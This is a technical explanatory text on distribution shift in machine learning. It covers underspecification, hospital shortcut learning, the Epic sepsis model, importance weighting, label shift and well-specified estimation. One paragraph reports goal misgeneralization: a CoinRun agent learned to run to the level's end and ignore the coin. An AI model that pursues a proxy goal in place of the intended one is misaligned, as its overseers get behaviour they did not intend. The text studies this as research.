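The hospital shortcut raised held-out accuracy, so a learner that maximizes accuracy had to use it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) study the case where a shortcut is no more accurate than the alternatives. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same held-out performance. Some of these models may work well in a new environment, but the procedure does not favour them.

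D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine this difference but not β or D individually. For instance, β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.1 per day. The standard equations then imply that about 15 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 1.5 percent in the second. They found that the starting value of D in the fitting procedure determined the forecast.

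They found the same ambiguity in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. On ordinary held-out images, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of these images, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The much wider spread is the sign of underspecification, not the large fall in accuracy, which all the copies shared. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly predicted which copies would do best on corrupted ones.

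Doctors diagnose acute kidney injury from blood tests. Routine tests usually take place in the morning, and patients who need closer monitoring have extra tests at other times, so the timing of a test helps to predict injury. But this relationship depends on the hospital's routines and may differ elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks on the records of 703,782 American patients, and all scored similarly on held-out data. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the networks' scores fell and varied more. Two networks that differed only in their random seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients and times. In a preliminary test, a network trained without the time stamps did just as well on held-out data, so the networks had not needed this shortcut to be accurate on such data.

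Language models had the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0 to 96.5 percent. They then tested whether the models still associated pronouns with occupations according to the share of women in each job, using sentences whose wording settles the answer. The correlation between these associations and American employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

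Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a more recent study by Olawale Salaudeen, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues. They found spurious associations in Civil Comments, a dataset of 2 million public comments from news sites that researchers use to test models. They concluded that developers should test large language models for reliance on such associations. The study showed that the data contain these associations, but it did not measure how much any current model uses them.

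The ambiguity can also concern the goal that a system pursues. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) studied agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. One agent played CoinRun, a platform game. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, so getting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ran to the end and ignored the coin. Testing it on new levels with the coin in the usual place would not have revealed this, because both goals lead to the same behaviour there.

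### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. An independent 2021 study led by Andrew Wong found an AUC of 0.63, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. The model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and 12 percent of its positive predictions were correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC across several external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

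These figures do not show what went wrong. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list several possible causes. One is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the orders predict sepsis but may come too late to be a useful warning. Another is that researchers compared the predictions with nonclinical definitions of sepsis. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that case definitions and the frequency of sepsis strongly influence these scores, so part of the gap between studies may come from measurement.

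Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, after each had made this adjustment. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model, which ran silently. Both models scored the same patients against the same definition of sepsis, so an easier population cannot explain the improvement. Because the new algorithm and the local adjustment were introduced together, the comparison does not separate their effects.

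Large differences between sites remain. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to flag patients who score 14 or more, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta would have to flag those who score 37 or more. At these thresholds, between 13 and 26 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site.

The share of flagged patients who have sepsis depends on how common sepsis is, even if nothing else changes. At Michigan, 4.1 percent of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, and the model wrongly flagged 17 percent of the others, so 13 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, only 1.8 percent of patients had sepsis, so the same detection and false-alarm rates would have reduced the share to 6 percent. The actual share was 20 percent, because the model wrongly flagged only 4 percent of patients there. A likely reason is that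 most MetroHealth patients left within hours and were easier to distinguish from sepsis cases than the patients at Michigan's large referral hospital.

According to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version as of August 2025, and more than 100 organizations still used the original.

### Testing on other data

Testing on data from another hospital or a later period can reveal failures that a random split misses. Such failures can appear even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 X-ray model had an AUC of 0.76 on one dataset and 0.67 on another from the same institution, collected over a longer period. These two figures alone don't establish what caused the drop.

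An external test can also miss a shortcut that still works in the new data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, and that both of their datasets contained the same difference in how patients were positioned. Some of the AUC of 0.70 to 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts too. Chest tubes are a clearer case. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so in many datasets the tube is easier to detect than the collapse. A model that relies on the tube could do well on every hospital's archived images and still miss collapsed lungs in newly arrived patients, who have no tube yet.

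Researchers can also test for particular shortcuts directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) built networks that each detect one kind of image artefact, then checked whether these networks could separate COVID-19 cases from the rest. It found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method can find only shortcuts based on artefacts its users think to test. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) recommends checking the data before training and warns that adding data does not necessarily prevent shortcut learning.

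D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for underspecified models. These tests change the inputs in ways that matter for the application, as in the kidney example. Results on different stress tests often had little relation to each other, so passing one is weak evidence that a model will pass the others. Copies trained in the same way can behave differently, so each result applies only to the copy tested, and developers who retrain a model have to repeat the tests.

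## The case for reweighting the training data

Advocates of reweighting hold that the target risk can still be estimated under covariate shift. If only P(X) changes, the relation between inputs and outcomes is the same in the source and the target, but the training cases occur in the wrong proportions. An analyst can correct the proportions by giving some cases more weight than others, as pollsters do when too few young people answer a survey. Reweighting requires labelled data from the source and a sample of inputs from the target, but no target outcomes.

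### The risk identity

Write w(x) = P_T(x)/P_S(x) for the importance weight of an input x, and r(x) for the expected loss of a fixed rule f there. Then

R_T(f) = Σ_x P_T(x) r(x)
= Σ_x P_S(x) · [P_T(x)/P_S(x)] · r(x)
= E_S[w(X) ℓ(Y, f(X))]

The first line relies on covariate shift, which means that P(Y|X), and therefore r(x), is the same in both distributions. The second line multiplies and divides by P_S(x), which must be above zero wherever P_T(x) is. The last line is an expectation over the source, so a weighted average of losses on source cases estimates the target risk without bias.

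The classifier misreads 5 percent of clear scans and 25 percent of blurred ones. Clear scans make up 80 percent of the total at its own hospital and 40 percent at the second, so a clear scan gets the weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and a blurred one 0.6/0.2 = 3. The weighted error rate is 0.8 × 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 3 × 25% = 17%, which is the true rate at the second hospital. It can be calculated without any diagnoses from that hospital. At the third hospital, only the relation between scan and disease differs, so both weights are 1 and the formula gives 9 percent, although the true rate is again 17 percent. Weighting corrects for a change in P(X) but not for a change in P(Y|X).

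### Fitting a model for the target

The same weights can go into training. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked this out for maximum likelihood, which chooses from a family of distributions p(y|x, θ) the parameter θ that makes the observed outcomes most probable. As source data accumulate, the estimate approaches the θ that minimizes

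Σ_x P_S(x) · KL( P(·|x) ‖ p(·|x, θ) )

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are equal. If the family contains the true P(y|x), one value of θ makes every term zero, so P_S(x) doesn't matter. If it doesn't, the family is misspecified, and unweighted maximum likelihood converges to the best member for the source, which is generally not the best for the target. Multiplying each case's log-likelihood by w(x) replaces P_S(x) with P_T(x), so the weighted estimate converges to the best member for the target.

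The utility that fits a straight line to electricity demand is in this position, because least squares is maximum likelihood with normal errors of constant variance. Days at 8 °C make up 2 percent of the utility's own record but 50 percent of the colder region's, so they get a weight of 25. Days at 18 °C make up 49 percent of the first and 50 percent of the second, so they get 1.02, and days at 28 °C get 0. The weighted line matches the true demand at both 8 °C and 18 °C, which reduces the average error in the colder region from 27 units to zero. At 28 °C the line predicts a demand of 70 when the true demand is 130, and this error is harmless only because the colder region has no such days. The utility would therefore have to compute new weights and fit a new line for each new target region.

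A curve would fit all three temperatures without weights, and some critics conclude that a sufficiently complex model makes weighting unnecessary. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, reply that overly complex models have high variance, so analysts must choose a level of complexity. They usually do this by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data and picks the model that predicts it best. Under covariate shift, the held-out data come from the wrong distribution. Only 2 percent of the utility's held-out days are cold, so if demand is noisy and data are few, cross-validation may well pick the line over the curve. In theory, weighting the held-out losses removes this bias almost entirely. The argument concerns the choice between models, so it applies even where weights hardly change the fitted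 model, as often happens with deep networks.

### Estimating the weights

P_S(x) and P_T(x) are unknown, so the analyst has to estimate their ratio from the two samples of inputs. Most methods estimate the ratio directly instead of estimating each density and dividing, because density estimation is hard when there are many input variables, and division magnifies the errors wherever the source density is small.

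One method uses a classifier. The analyst pools n_S source inputs and n_T target inputs, marks each with its origin, and trains a classifier to predict the origin. By Bayes' rule,

w(x) = (n_S/n_T) · P(target|x) / P(source|x)

With 1,000 source cases and 500 target cases, an input that the classifier assigns to the target with probability 0.8 gets the weight 2 × 0.8/0.2 = 8. Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues (2021) point out in *Stratified Learning* that any classifier that outputs probabilities works. Logistic regression is a common choice. The probabilities have to be accurate, though. If the classifier gives a case a 1 percent chance of coming from the source when the true chance is 2 percent, the weight is about twice what it should be.

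Kernel mean matching, which Jiayuan Huang, Alexander Smola and colleagues proposed in 2006, skips the probabilities. It looks for weights βᵢ on the source inputs that make their averages agree with those of the target inputs x′ⱼ, by minimizing

‖ (1/n_S) Σᵢ βᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/n_T) Σⱼ φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²

where φ(x) is a list of features of x. If φ(x) is just x, the weights match the means. If it includes x², they match the variances too. A Gaussian kernel, which scores the similarity of two inputs by their distance, corresponds to an infinite list of features, and two distributions agree on all of its averages only if they are identical. The computer never handles the infinite list, because the minimization needs only the kernel's value for each pair of inputs. Two constraints keep each βᵢ between zero and a ceiling and the average weight close to 1.

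The result depends on the kernel's width, which sets how near two inputs must be to count as similar. Kernel mean matching gives weights only at the training inputs, so there is no direct way to check a width on held-out cases. Sugiyama and colleagues designed the Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP) to get round this. It models the weight as a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on some of the target inputs:

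ŵ(x) = Σ_l α_l K(x, c_l), with every α_l ≥ 0

If ŵ is right, ŵ(x)P_S(x) equals P_T(x). KLIEP therefore minimizes the divergence between the two:

KL(P_T ‖ ŵP_S) = E_T[log(P_T(X)/P_S(X))] − E_T[log ŵ(X)]

Only the second term depends on the α_l, so the procedure maximizes the average of log ŵ over the target inputs. It also requires ŵ to average 1 over the source inputs, since ŵP_S must be a probability distribution. Any local maximum of this problem is also a global maximum, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a worse one. The analyst chooses the width that gives the highest average log ŵ on held-out target inputs. Target inputs are unlabeled and often plentiful, so the analyst can usually spare some.

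In *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues compared these methods on nine benchmark datasets with 7 to 21 inputs. In each run, they used 100 training cases and 500 test cases. They selected the test cases by the value of one input, so P(Y|X) stayed the same by design.

| Source of the weights | Average test error (unweighted = 1) |
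|---|---|
| KLIEP | 0.94 |
| Kernel mean matching, three kernel widths | 0.98, 1.00 and 1.20 |
| Classifier (logistic regression) | 1.06 |
| Two separate density estimates | 1.07 |

KLIEP reduced the average error on all nine datasets, by 1 to 14 percent. Those gains are modest given that its inventors tested it on shifts that satisfied its main assumption, and the results varied a good deal from run to run. The classifier and the separate density estimates did worse on average than no weighting.

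### Effective sample size

Even perfect weights have a cost, because a weighted average depends mostly on the cases with large weights. Statisticians measure the cost by the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size, n_eff, equals n if all the weights are equal and approaches 1 if a single case dominates. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, show that n_eff/n approaches 1/E_S[w²] as the sample grows. For the utility, this limit is 1/(0.02 × 25² + 0.49 × 1.02²), or 7.7 percent. In a record of 1,000 days, the 20 cold days carry half the total weight, and the whole record is worth about as much as 77 days from the colder region.

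The share is easy to work out for a normal input with variance 1 whose mean moves from 0 to m. The ratio of the two densities is w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2), so

E_S[w²] = E_S[exp(2mX − m²)] = exp(2m² − m²) = exp(m²)

and n_eff is about n · exp(−m²). If d independent inputs all move by m, their weights multiply and the exponent becomes −dm².

| Shift | Effective share | Worth of 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
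| One input moves by 0.5 | 78% | 77,900 |
| One input moves by 1 | 37% | 36,800 |
| One input moves by 2 | 1.8% | 1,830 |
| Ten inputs each move by 0.5 | 8.2% | 8,210 |
| Ten inputs each move by 1 | 0.0045% | 5 |

In the last row, the effective sample size is about 1/22,000 of the number of source cases. Ten shifts of one standard deviation, each in a different input, together move the target to a region where the source has hardly any data, even though one such shift is unremarkable. Half of the target cases lie beyond a boundary that only about one in 1,300 source cases crosses.

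Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding an input can never raise the limiting share, and can lower it even if the input is unrelated to the outcome. In one simulation, only the first input affected the outcome. They trained decision trees on a million cases with the exact weights and added other inputs whose distributions shifted. The trees' errors on the target grew as the effective sample size shrank. Decision trees are good at ignoring irrelevant inputs, so the weights probably caused the increase in error.

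Maia Polo and Vicente suggest discarding inputs before computing weights. They took ten real datasets, added columns of noise to most of them to bring the number of inputs to 32, and split the data so that the effective share was below 1 percent. Trees that used a few selected inputs and estimated weights did better than unweighted trees, and often much better than trees that used every input and the true weights. The experiment favoured some form of correction, because they kept only the splits in which the shift had done the most damage. Discarding inputs can also mean that covariate shift no longer holds for the inputs that remain, by Tasche's theorem. Maia Polo and Vicente acknowledge this risk, and they select inputs based on how informative they are about the outcome.

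### Overlap and extreme weights

Weighting also requires overlap, which means that every kind of input that occurs in the target must also occur in the source. Suppose the first hospital had no blurred scans. Every labelled scan would be clear, and an analyst who took a weighted average, with the weights rescaled to sum to the number of scans, would estimate the error rate at the second hospital as 5 percent. The analyst could detect the mistake only by comparing the two sets of inputs, for instance by finding that a classifier tells them apart too well. Zech and colleagues' network is such a classifier, because it almost never misclassified one hospital's X-rays as another's. Weights computed from it would be close to zero for almost every source image and enormous for any that it misclassified as a target image.

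Between full overlap and none, the guarantees weaken gradually. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, give bounds for weights that the analyst knows exactly. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a finite set H of candidate rules, with probability at least 1 − δ every rule f in H satisfies

R_T(f) ≤ R̂_w(f) + 2MC/(3n) + √( 2 E_S[w²] C / n ), where C = log|H| + log(1/δ)

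R̂_w is the weighted training loss and M is the largest possible weight. Since the effective sample size n_eff is n/E_S[w²], the square root has the same form as in a standard bound, with n_eff in place of n. For 1,000 candidate rules, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the two added terms total 0.045 with no shift and 0.18 with the utility's weights. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same kind, so a tighter proof could not remove the dependence on E_S[w²].

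The weights are often unbounded. If an input is standard normal in training and its mean shifts to m > 0 at test time, its weight is exp(mx − m²/2), which grows without limit as x increases. Cortes and colleagues show that learning still succeeds if the weights' second moment under the training distribution, E_S[w²], is finite. However, their simplest error bound for this case shrinks in proportion to n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving the bound takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of four times.

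When source and target inputs are both normally distributed but differ in spread, E_S[w²] is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 71 percent of the target's. Cortes and colleagues tested a two-dimensional classification task with one ratio above this limit and one below it. The error rate fell fairly quickly with more training data when the ratio was 75 percent, but when the ratio was 30 percent, the error rate was still close to 50 percent after 5,000 training cases, no better than guessing. In that case the source was concentrated near the middle of the target, so the sample contained very few outlying points. Those few got huge weights and largely determined which rule the learner chose.

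Practitioners commonly respond by clipping the weights, which means replacing every weight above some ceiling with the ceiling. This limits the influence of any single case but brings back some of the bias. If the hospital clips the weight of blurred scans from 3 to 2 and rescales, its estimate for the second hospital falls from 17 to 15 percent. In the classification task with the 75 percent ratio, clipping made no difference until it reached the largest 1 percent of weights, where it made the results worse. Those weights were correct, however, and Cortes and colleagues expect clipping to be more useful when large weights come from estimation errors.

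They did better by sorting the cases by weight, dividing them into groups and giving each case its group's average weight. Using a single group is the same as not weighting, while giving each case its own group is the same as full weighting. They used cross-validation to choose a number of groups between these extremes, and the method converged faster than using the exact weights. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also pool similar cases in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, arguing that weights estimated for isolated points absorb noise from the validation data used to set them.

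Autenrieth and colleagues drop the weights altogether. They use a classifier to estimate each case's probability of coming from the source, divide all cases into five groups by this probability, and train a separate model in each group. Among cases with the same probability, source and target have the same distribution. The probabilities within a group are similar but not identical, so some bias remains, but no single case can dominate. They applied the method to supernovae, where brighter objects are more likely to enter the training data. It achieved an AUC of 0.958, the best reported on the updated version of a standard classification challenge, and outperformed the importance weighting methods they compared it with.

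### Correcting label shift

For label shift, the same derivation gives R_T(f) = E_S[w(Y) ℓ(Y, f(X))], with w(y) = P_T(y)/P_S(y). The target data has no labels, so P_T(y) cannot be found by counting classes. Black-box shift estimation, which Zachary Lipton, Yu-Xiang Wang and Alexander Smola proposed in 2018, recovers the target class proportions from the predictions of any existing classifier.

Suppose that on held-out source data a spam filter flags 90 percent of spam and 5 percent of legitimate email. If the wording within each class has not changed, these rates still hold in the target. The filter now flags 64.5 percent of all incoming email. If p is the new share of spam, then

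0.90 p + 0.05 (1 − p) = 0.645

so p = 0.70. If spam made up 30 percent of the source, the weights are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33 for spam and 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 for legitimate email. The analyst can retrain with these weights. If the filter already outputs good probabilities, it is enough to multiply the odds of spam by 2.33/0.43 = 5.4. With more than two classes, the single equation becomes a system with one equation for each class.

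The filter can be inaccurate, as long as it flags spam and legitimate email at different enough rates. If it flagged 50 percent of spam and 40 percent of legitimate email, a one-percentage-point error in the share of flagged email would move the estimate of p by ten points, compared with 1.2 points for the better filter. Every class in the target data must also occur in the source data.

The weights depend only on the class, so the number of inputs does not affect the effective sample size. For the spam filter, the effective sample size is 1/(0.70²/0.30 + 0.30²/0.70), or 57 percent, of the actual one, however many words the filter reads. Weighting by class therefore has a large advantage over weighting by inputs, but it assumes that the wording of spam has not changed.

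### Covariate shift combined with selective labels

A hospital that wants to adopt a model from elsewhere often faces two problems at once. Its patients differ from those in the source, and the source recorded the outcome only for patients whose doctors ordered a test. Ulichney and Coston estimate a fixed model's target risk in this situation. They make four assumptions:

1. Among source patients with the same recorded inputs, the outcome is unrelated to whether anyone recorded it.
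2. P(Y|X) is the same in source and target.
3. Every kind of source patient has at least some minimum chance of a recorded outcome.
4. The ratio P_T(x)/P_S(x) never exceeds some fixed limit.

Let D equal 1 if a source patient's outcome is on record, and let π_S(x) be the probability of this for source patients with inputs x. Then

R_T(f) = E_S[ w(X) · D/π_S(X) · ℓ(Y, f(X)) ]

The first factor corrects for the different mix of patients and the second for the missing outcomes. If a kind of patient is twice as common in the target as in the source, and a quarter of those in the source were tested, each tested patient of that kind counts 2 × 4 = 8 times. Multiplying two estimated weights also multiplies their errors, which makes the plain weighted average unstable.

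There is another route to the same quantity. The analyst trains a second model, μ̂(x), to predict the first model's loss from the inputs, using the labelled source patients, and averages its predictions over the target patients. This avoids large weights but inherits any error in μ̂. Ulichney and Coston combine the two:

R̂_T = (1/n_T) [ Σ μ̂(xⱼ) over target patients + Σ v̂(xᵢ) (ℓᵢ − μ̂(xᵢ)) over labelled source patients ]

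Here v(x) = P(target|x)/P(labelled source|x), the number of target patients each labelled source patient represents. The second sum compares μ̂ with recorded outcomes. If μ̂ predicts an average loss of 0.20 in the target, but labelled patients' actual losses exceed their predictions by a weighted average of 0.02, the estimate becomes 0.22. If μ̂ is right, the differences average zero under any weights. If it is wrong, correct weights make the differences cancel its error. When both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two errors, so errors of about 10 percent in each leave a bias of around 1 percent. In double machine learning, the analyst fits the weights and μ̂ on separate data from those used in the final average. This gives valid confidence intervals in large samples even if flexible learners estimate the weights and μ̂, provided the estimates converge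 fast enough.

Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to American intensive care units. They trained a model on one typical hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age or ethnicity. They used real inputs but simulated the outcomes so that they knew the true risk. They made older patients more likely to have the bad outcome and, in successive runs, less and less likely to have it recorded.

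Their estimator had the smallest bias at all three hospitals. An estimator that corrected only for covariate shift overestimated the model's error, by more as recording became more selective. One that corrected only for selective labels was almost unbiased at a hospital without covariate shift, but not at the others. Multiplying the two weights without the second model was also considerably biased. Their estimator's advantage in total error, which counts both bias and random variation, was less consistent. The covariate-shift correction alone did about as well at one hospital, and the selective-labels correction alone did about as well at another, but an analyst would not know in advance which one was enough. At the third hospital, the results were too uncertain to rank the methods.

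They then used real outcomes from four laboratory tests, recorded only if a doctor had ordered the test. For a blood marker of heart strain, the model's error on the source's recorded cases was well below the error they estimated for two of the new hospitals. A hospital that relied on the source figure would have expected the model to be more accurate than the estimate suggests. Nobody knows the outcomes of the untested patients, so this experiment cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

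The runs with simulated outcomes satisfied the first two assumptions by construction. In further simulations, Ulichney and Coston violated each assumption in turn. Their estimator performed well with rare labels and large density ratios. But the bias of every estimator grew with the size of the violation when an unrecorded variable influenced both the outcome and whether it was recorded, as the references do in the loan example, or when P(Y|X) differed between source and target.

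## The case for one flexible model trained on all the data

The utility needed importance weights because it had fitted a straight line to a curved relation. Some researchers conclude that it should have used a more flexible model. A model that can represent P(Y|X) can learn a single relation from all the available cases and apply it under any distribution of inputs. They add that, in practice, a broader training set leaves fewer environments that are new to the model.

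### When the model class contains the true relation

If the family p(y|x, θ) contains the true P(y|x) at the parameter value θ*, Shimodaira's analysis implies that θ* is the best choice under any distribution of inputs, so an analyst doesn't need weights to find it. In *Lecture 3* of a course on transfer learning, Feng and Tian (2024) call this adapting to covariate shift for free.

Weights still have a cost, because they make the estimate depend on fewer cases. Shimodaira showed in 2000 that, with a correct family and a large sample, ordinary maximum likelihood is the most precise of all the weighted versions. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, compared it with every possible method that learns from labelled source data. They proved that its excess risk, the amount by which its target risk exceeds that of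 θ*, shrinks at the rate

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

up to a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices. Each is the expected second derivative of the loss −log p(y|x, θ) at θ*, taken over source inputs for I_S and over target inputs for I_T. A large second derivative means that the loss rises steeply as the parameter moves away from its true value.

I_S measures how precisely the source data determine the parameter, because in large samples the estimate varies around θ* with covariance I_S⁻¹/n. I_T measures how much errors in the parameter matter in the target, where an error e raises the risk by about ½ eᵀ I_T e. Averaged over the possible errors, this increase in risk is tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(2n), where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is large if predictions in the target depend on aspects of the parameter that the source data barely determine.

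Ge and colleagues also proved that for any method, there are parameter values at which its expected excess risk is at least the trace divided by 50n. Maximum likelihood on source data alone is therefore minimax optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors, which means that no method can improve on its worst-case risk by more than those factors.

One of their examples is the linear regression Y = Xᵀβ + noise, with independent normal inputs of variance 1. If the means of the d inputs move by the vector α, the trace is d + ‖α‖². With one input that moves by 1, the trace rises from 1 to 2, so the analyst needs twice as much data as without a shift. The corresponding figure for the weighted estimator in large samples is 6.8. With ten inputs that each move by 1, the trace rises from 10 to 20, while the weighted figure is about 280,000. This is the shift that reduced 100,000 weighted cases to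 an effective sample of 5. The shift only doubles the data needed in the unweighted regression because an analyst who knows that the relation is linear can extend the line into the region where the source has hardly any data.

Even a correct model can have a large excess risk after some shifts. If the utility fits a parabola to its three temperatures, the curve passes through the average recorded demand at 8 °C and 18 °C with or without weights, which removes the straight line's bias. But only 20 of every 1,000 recorded days are cold, and the trace is 26 for the colder region compared with 3 for the warm one. The excess risk due to noise is therefore nearly nine times as large in the colder region, and no other method could do much better with the same data.

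The guarantee also holds only above a minimum sample size, which can be large. For logistic regression, Ge and colleagues derive a threshold that grows with the fourth power of the number of inputs, though they acknowledge that it may be higher than necessary.

### Kernel and nearest-neighbour methods

The parabola has three parameters, and the analyst has to know that a parabola is right. Nonparametric methods assume much less about the shape of the relation. Kernel ridge regression, for example, searches a very large space of functions and penalizes rough ones:

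minimize (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

The norm ‖f‖ measures roughness, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, studied this method when the true function lies in the space and no importance weight exceeds a limit B. They proved that the unweighted version is minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors. The analyst must know B, because the best λ gets smaller as B grows, but doesn't need the weights themselves. For a space with D dimensions and noise variance σ², the error is of order

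B σ² D log n / n

so in the worst case a limit of 10 costs about as much as losing nine tenths of the data.

Ma and colleagues also found that plain empirical risk minimization can fail under covariate shift. If the analyst drops the penalty and instead allows only functions no rougher than the true one, the method is optimal without shift but not with it, because the allowed function closest to the noisy data under the source distribution may be far from the best one under the target distribution. If the weights are unbounded but have a finite second moment, their optimal method does use weights, capped at a carefully chosen value. The theory therefore supports training without weights only if the source covers the target reasonably well and the analyst chooses the penalty with the shift in mind.

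A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the most common outcome among the k training cases closest to the new one. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, describe how hard a shift is for such methods by a transfer exponent γ. It is the smallest number for which, around every typical target input and for every radius r,

P_S(ball of radius r) ≥ C · r^γ · P_T(ball of radius r)

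where C is a constant and r is a fraction of the width of the input space. If the weights are bounded, γ is 0. If the source lacks some region that the target contains, γ is infinite and source data are nearly useless. In between are cases that defeat ordinary weighting. For instance, if the source inputs fill a cube and the target inputs lie on a flat sheet inside it, the density ratio does not exist, but γ is only 1 and the classifier can still learn.

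Kpotufe and Martinet proved that no learner can improve on the resulting rates, even one that knows both input distributions exactly and could therefore compute perfect importance weights. Cortes and colleagues had used an example with two normal distributions to show the limits of weighting. Kpotufe and Martinet add that such an example may be hard for every approach when the two distributions are far enough apart.

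### When weighting wins again

These results assume that the model class contains the true relation. If it doesn't, weighting has the same advantage it had for the utility's straight line. Ge and colleagues construct such a case, with bounded weights, in which weighted maximum likelihood is minimax optimal.

They still consider the well-specified case increasingly relevant, because large modern models can represent almost any relation. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, accept that greater flexibility brings a model closer to this case, but point out that even a nonparametric class can exclude the true relation, for example if the class contains only smooth functions and the true function has a jump. They show that kernel ridge regression then converges to an approximation that depends on the weights,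 and that only the importance weights lead to the best approximation for the target distribution. How much this matters depends on how far the class is from the true relation, which is hard to measure where outcomes are scarce.

Advocates of weighting have also tried to reduce the variance that comes from shifts in irrelevant inputs. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses source labels to learn a short summary of the inputs, then estimates weights for the summary and trains a weighted predictor on it. If the summary keeps everything relevant to the outcome, the error bound depends on its dimension d instead of the number of inputs p, and shrinks like n^(−β/(2β+d)) for relations of smoothness β. With β = 2, halving the bound takes about 130,000 times as much data for 30 inputs, but about 11 times as much for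 a three-dimensional summary. The method had the highest average accuracy of four variants on six datasets. If the summary loses relevant information, however, P(Y|summary) can differ between source and target, which is the problem that Tasche's theorem describes.

### Importance weights in deep networks

A deep network often has enough parameters to classify every training case correctly. Importance weights make some training errors count more than others, so they may have little effect on a network that makes none. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* by training a network to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other and trained for 1,000 passes through the data.

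Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. The effect then faded, and for most weights the network ended up indistinguishable from one trained without weights. Networks trained with different weights, each combining the votes of nine training runs, agreed on 82 percent of test images on average. Single runs that differed only in random seed agreed on 78 percent. The effect faded even when the researchers mislabelled 5 percent of the training images so that the weights could in principle matter.

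The loss function explains why. For a correctly classified case with margin z (the score in favour of the right class), the standard cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−z). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w))

which is the loss of an unweighted case whose margin is smaller by log w. For a weight of 256, that is 5.5. Once a network separates the classes, it can keep reducing its loss by scaling up all its scores, and when the margins reach the hundreds, 5.5 hardly matters. A linear classifier ends up at the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest case of either class. This boundary depends on where the cases lie and not on how much each one counts. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave the formal account of Byrd and Lipton's observation.

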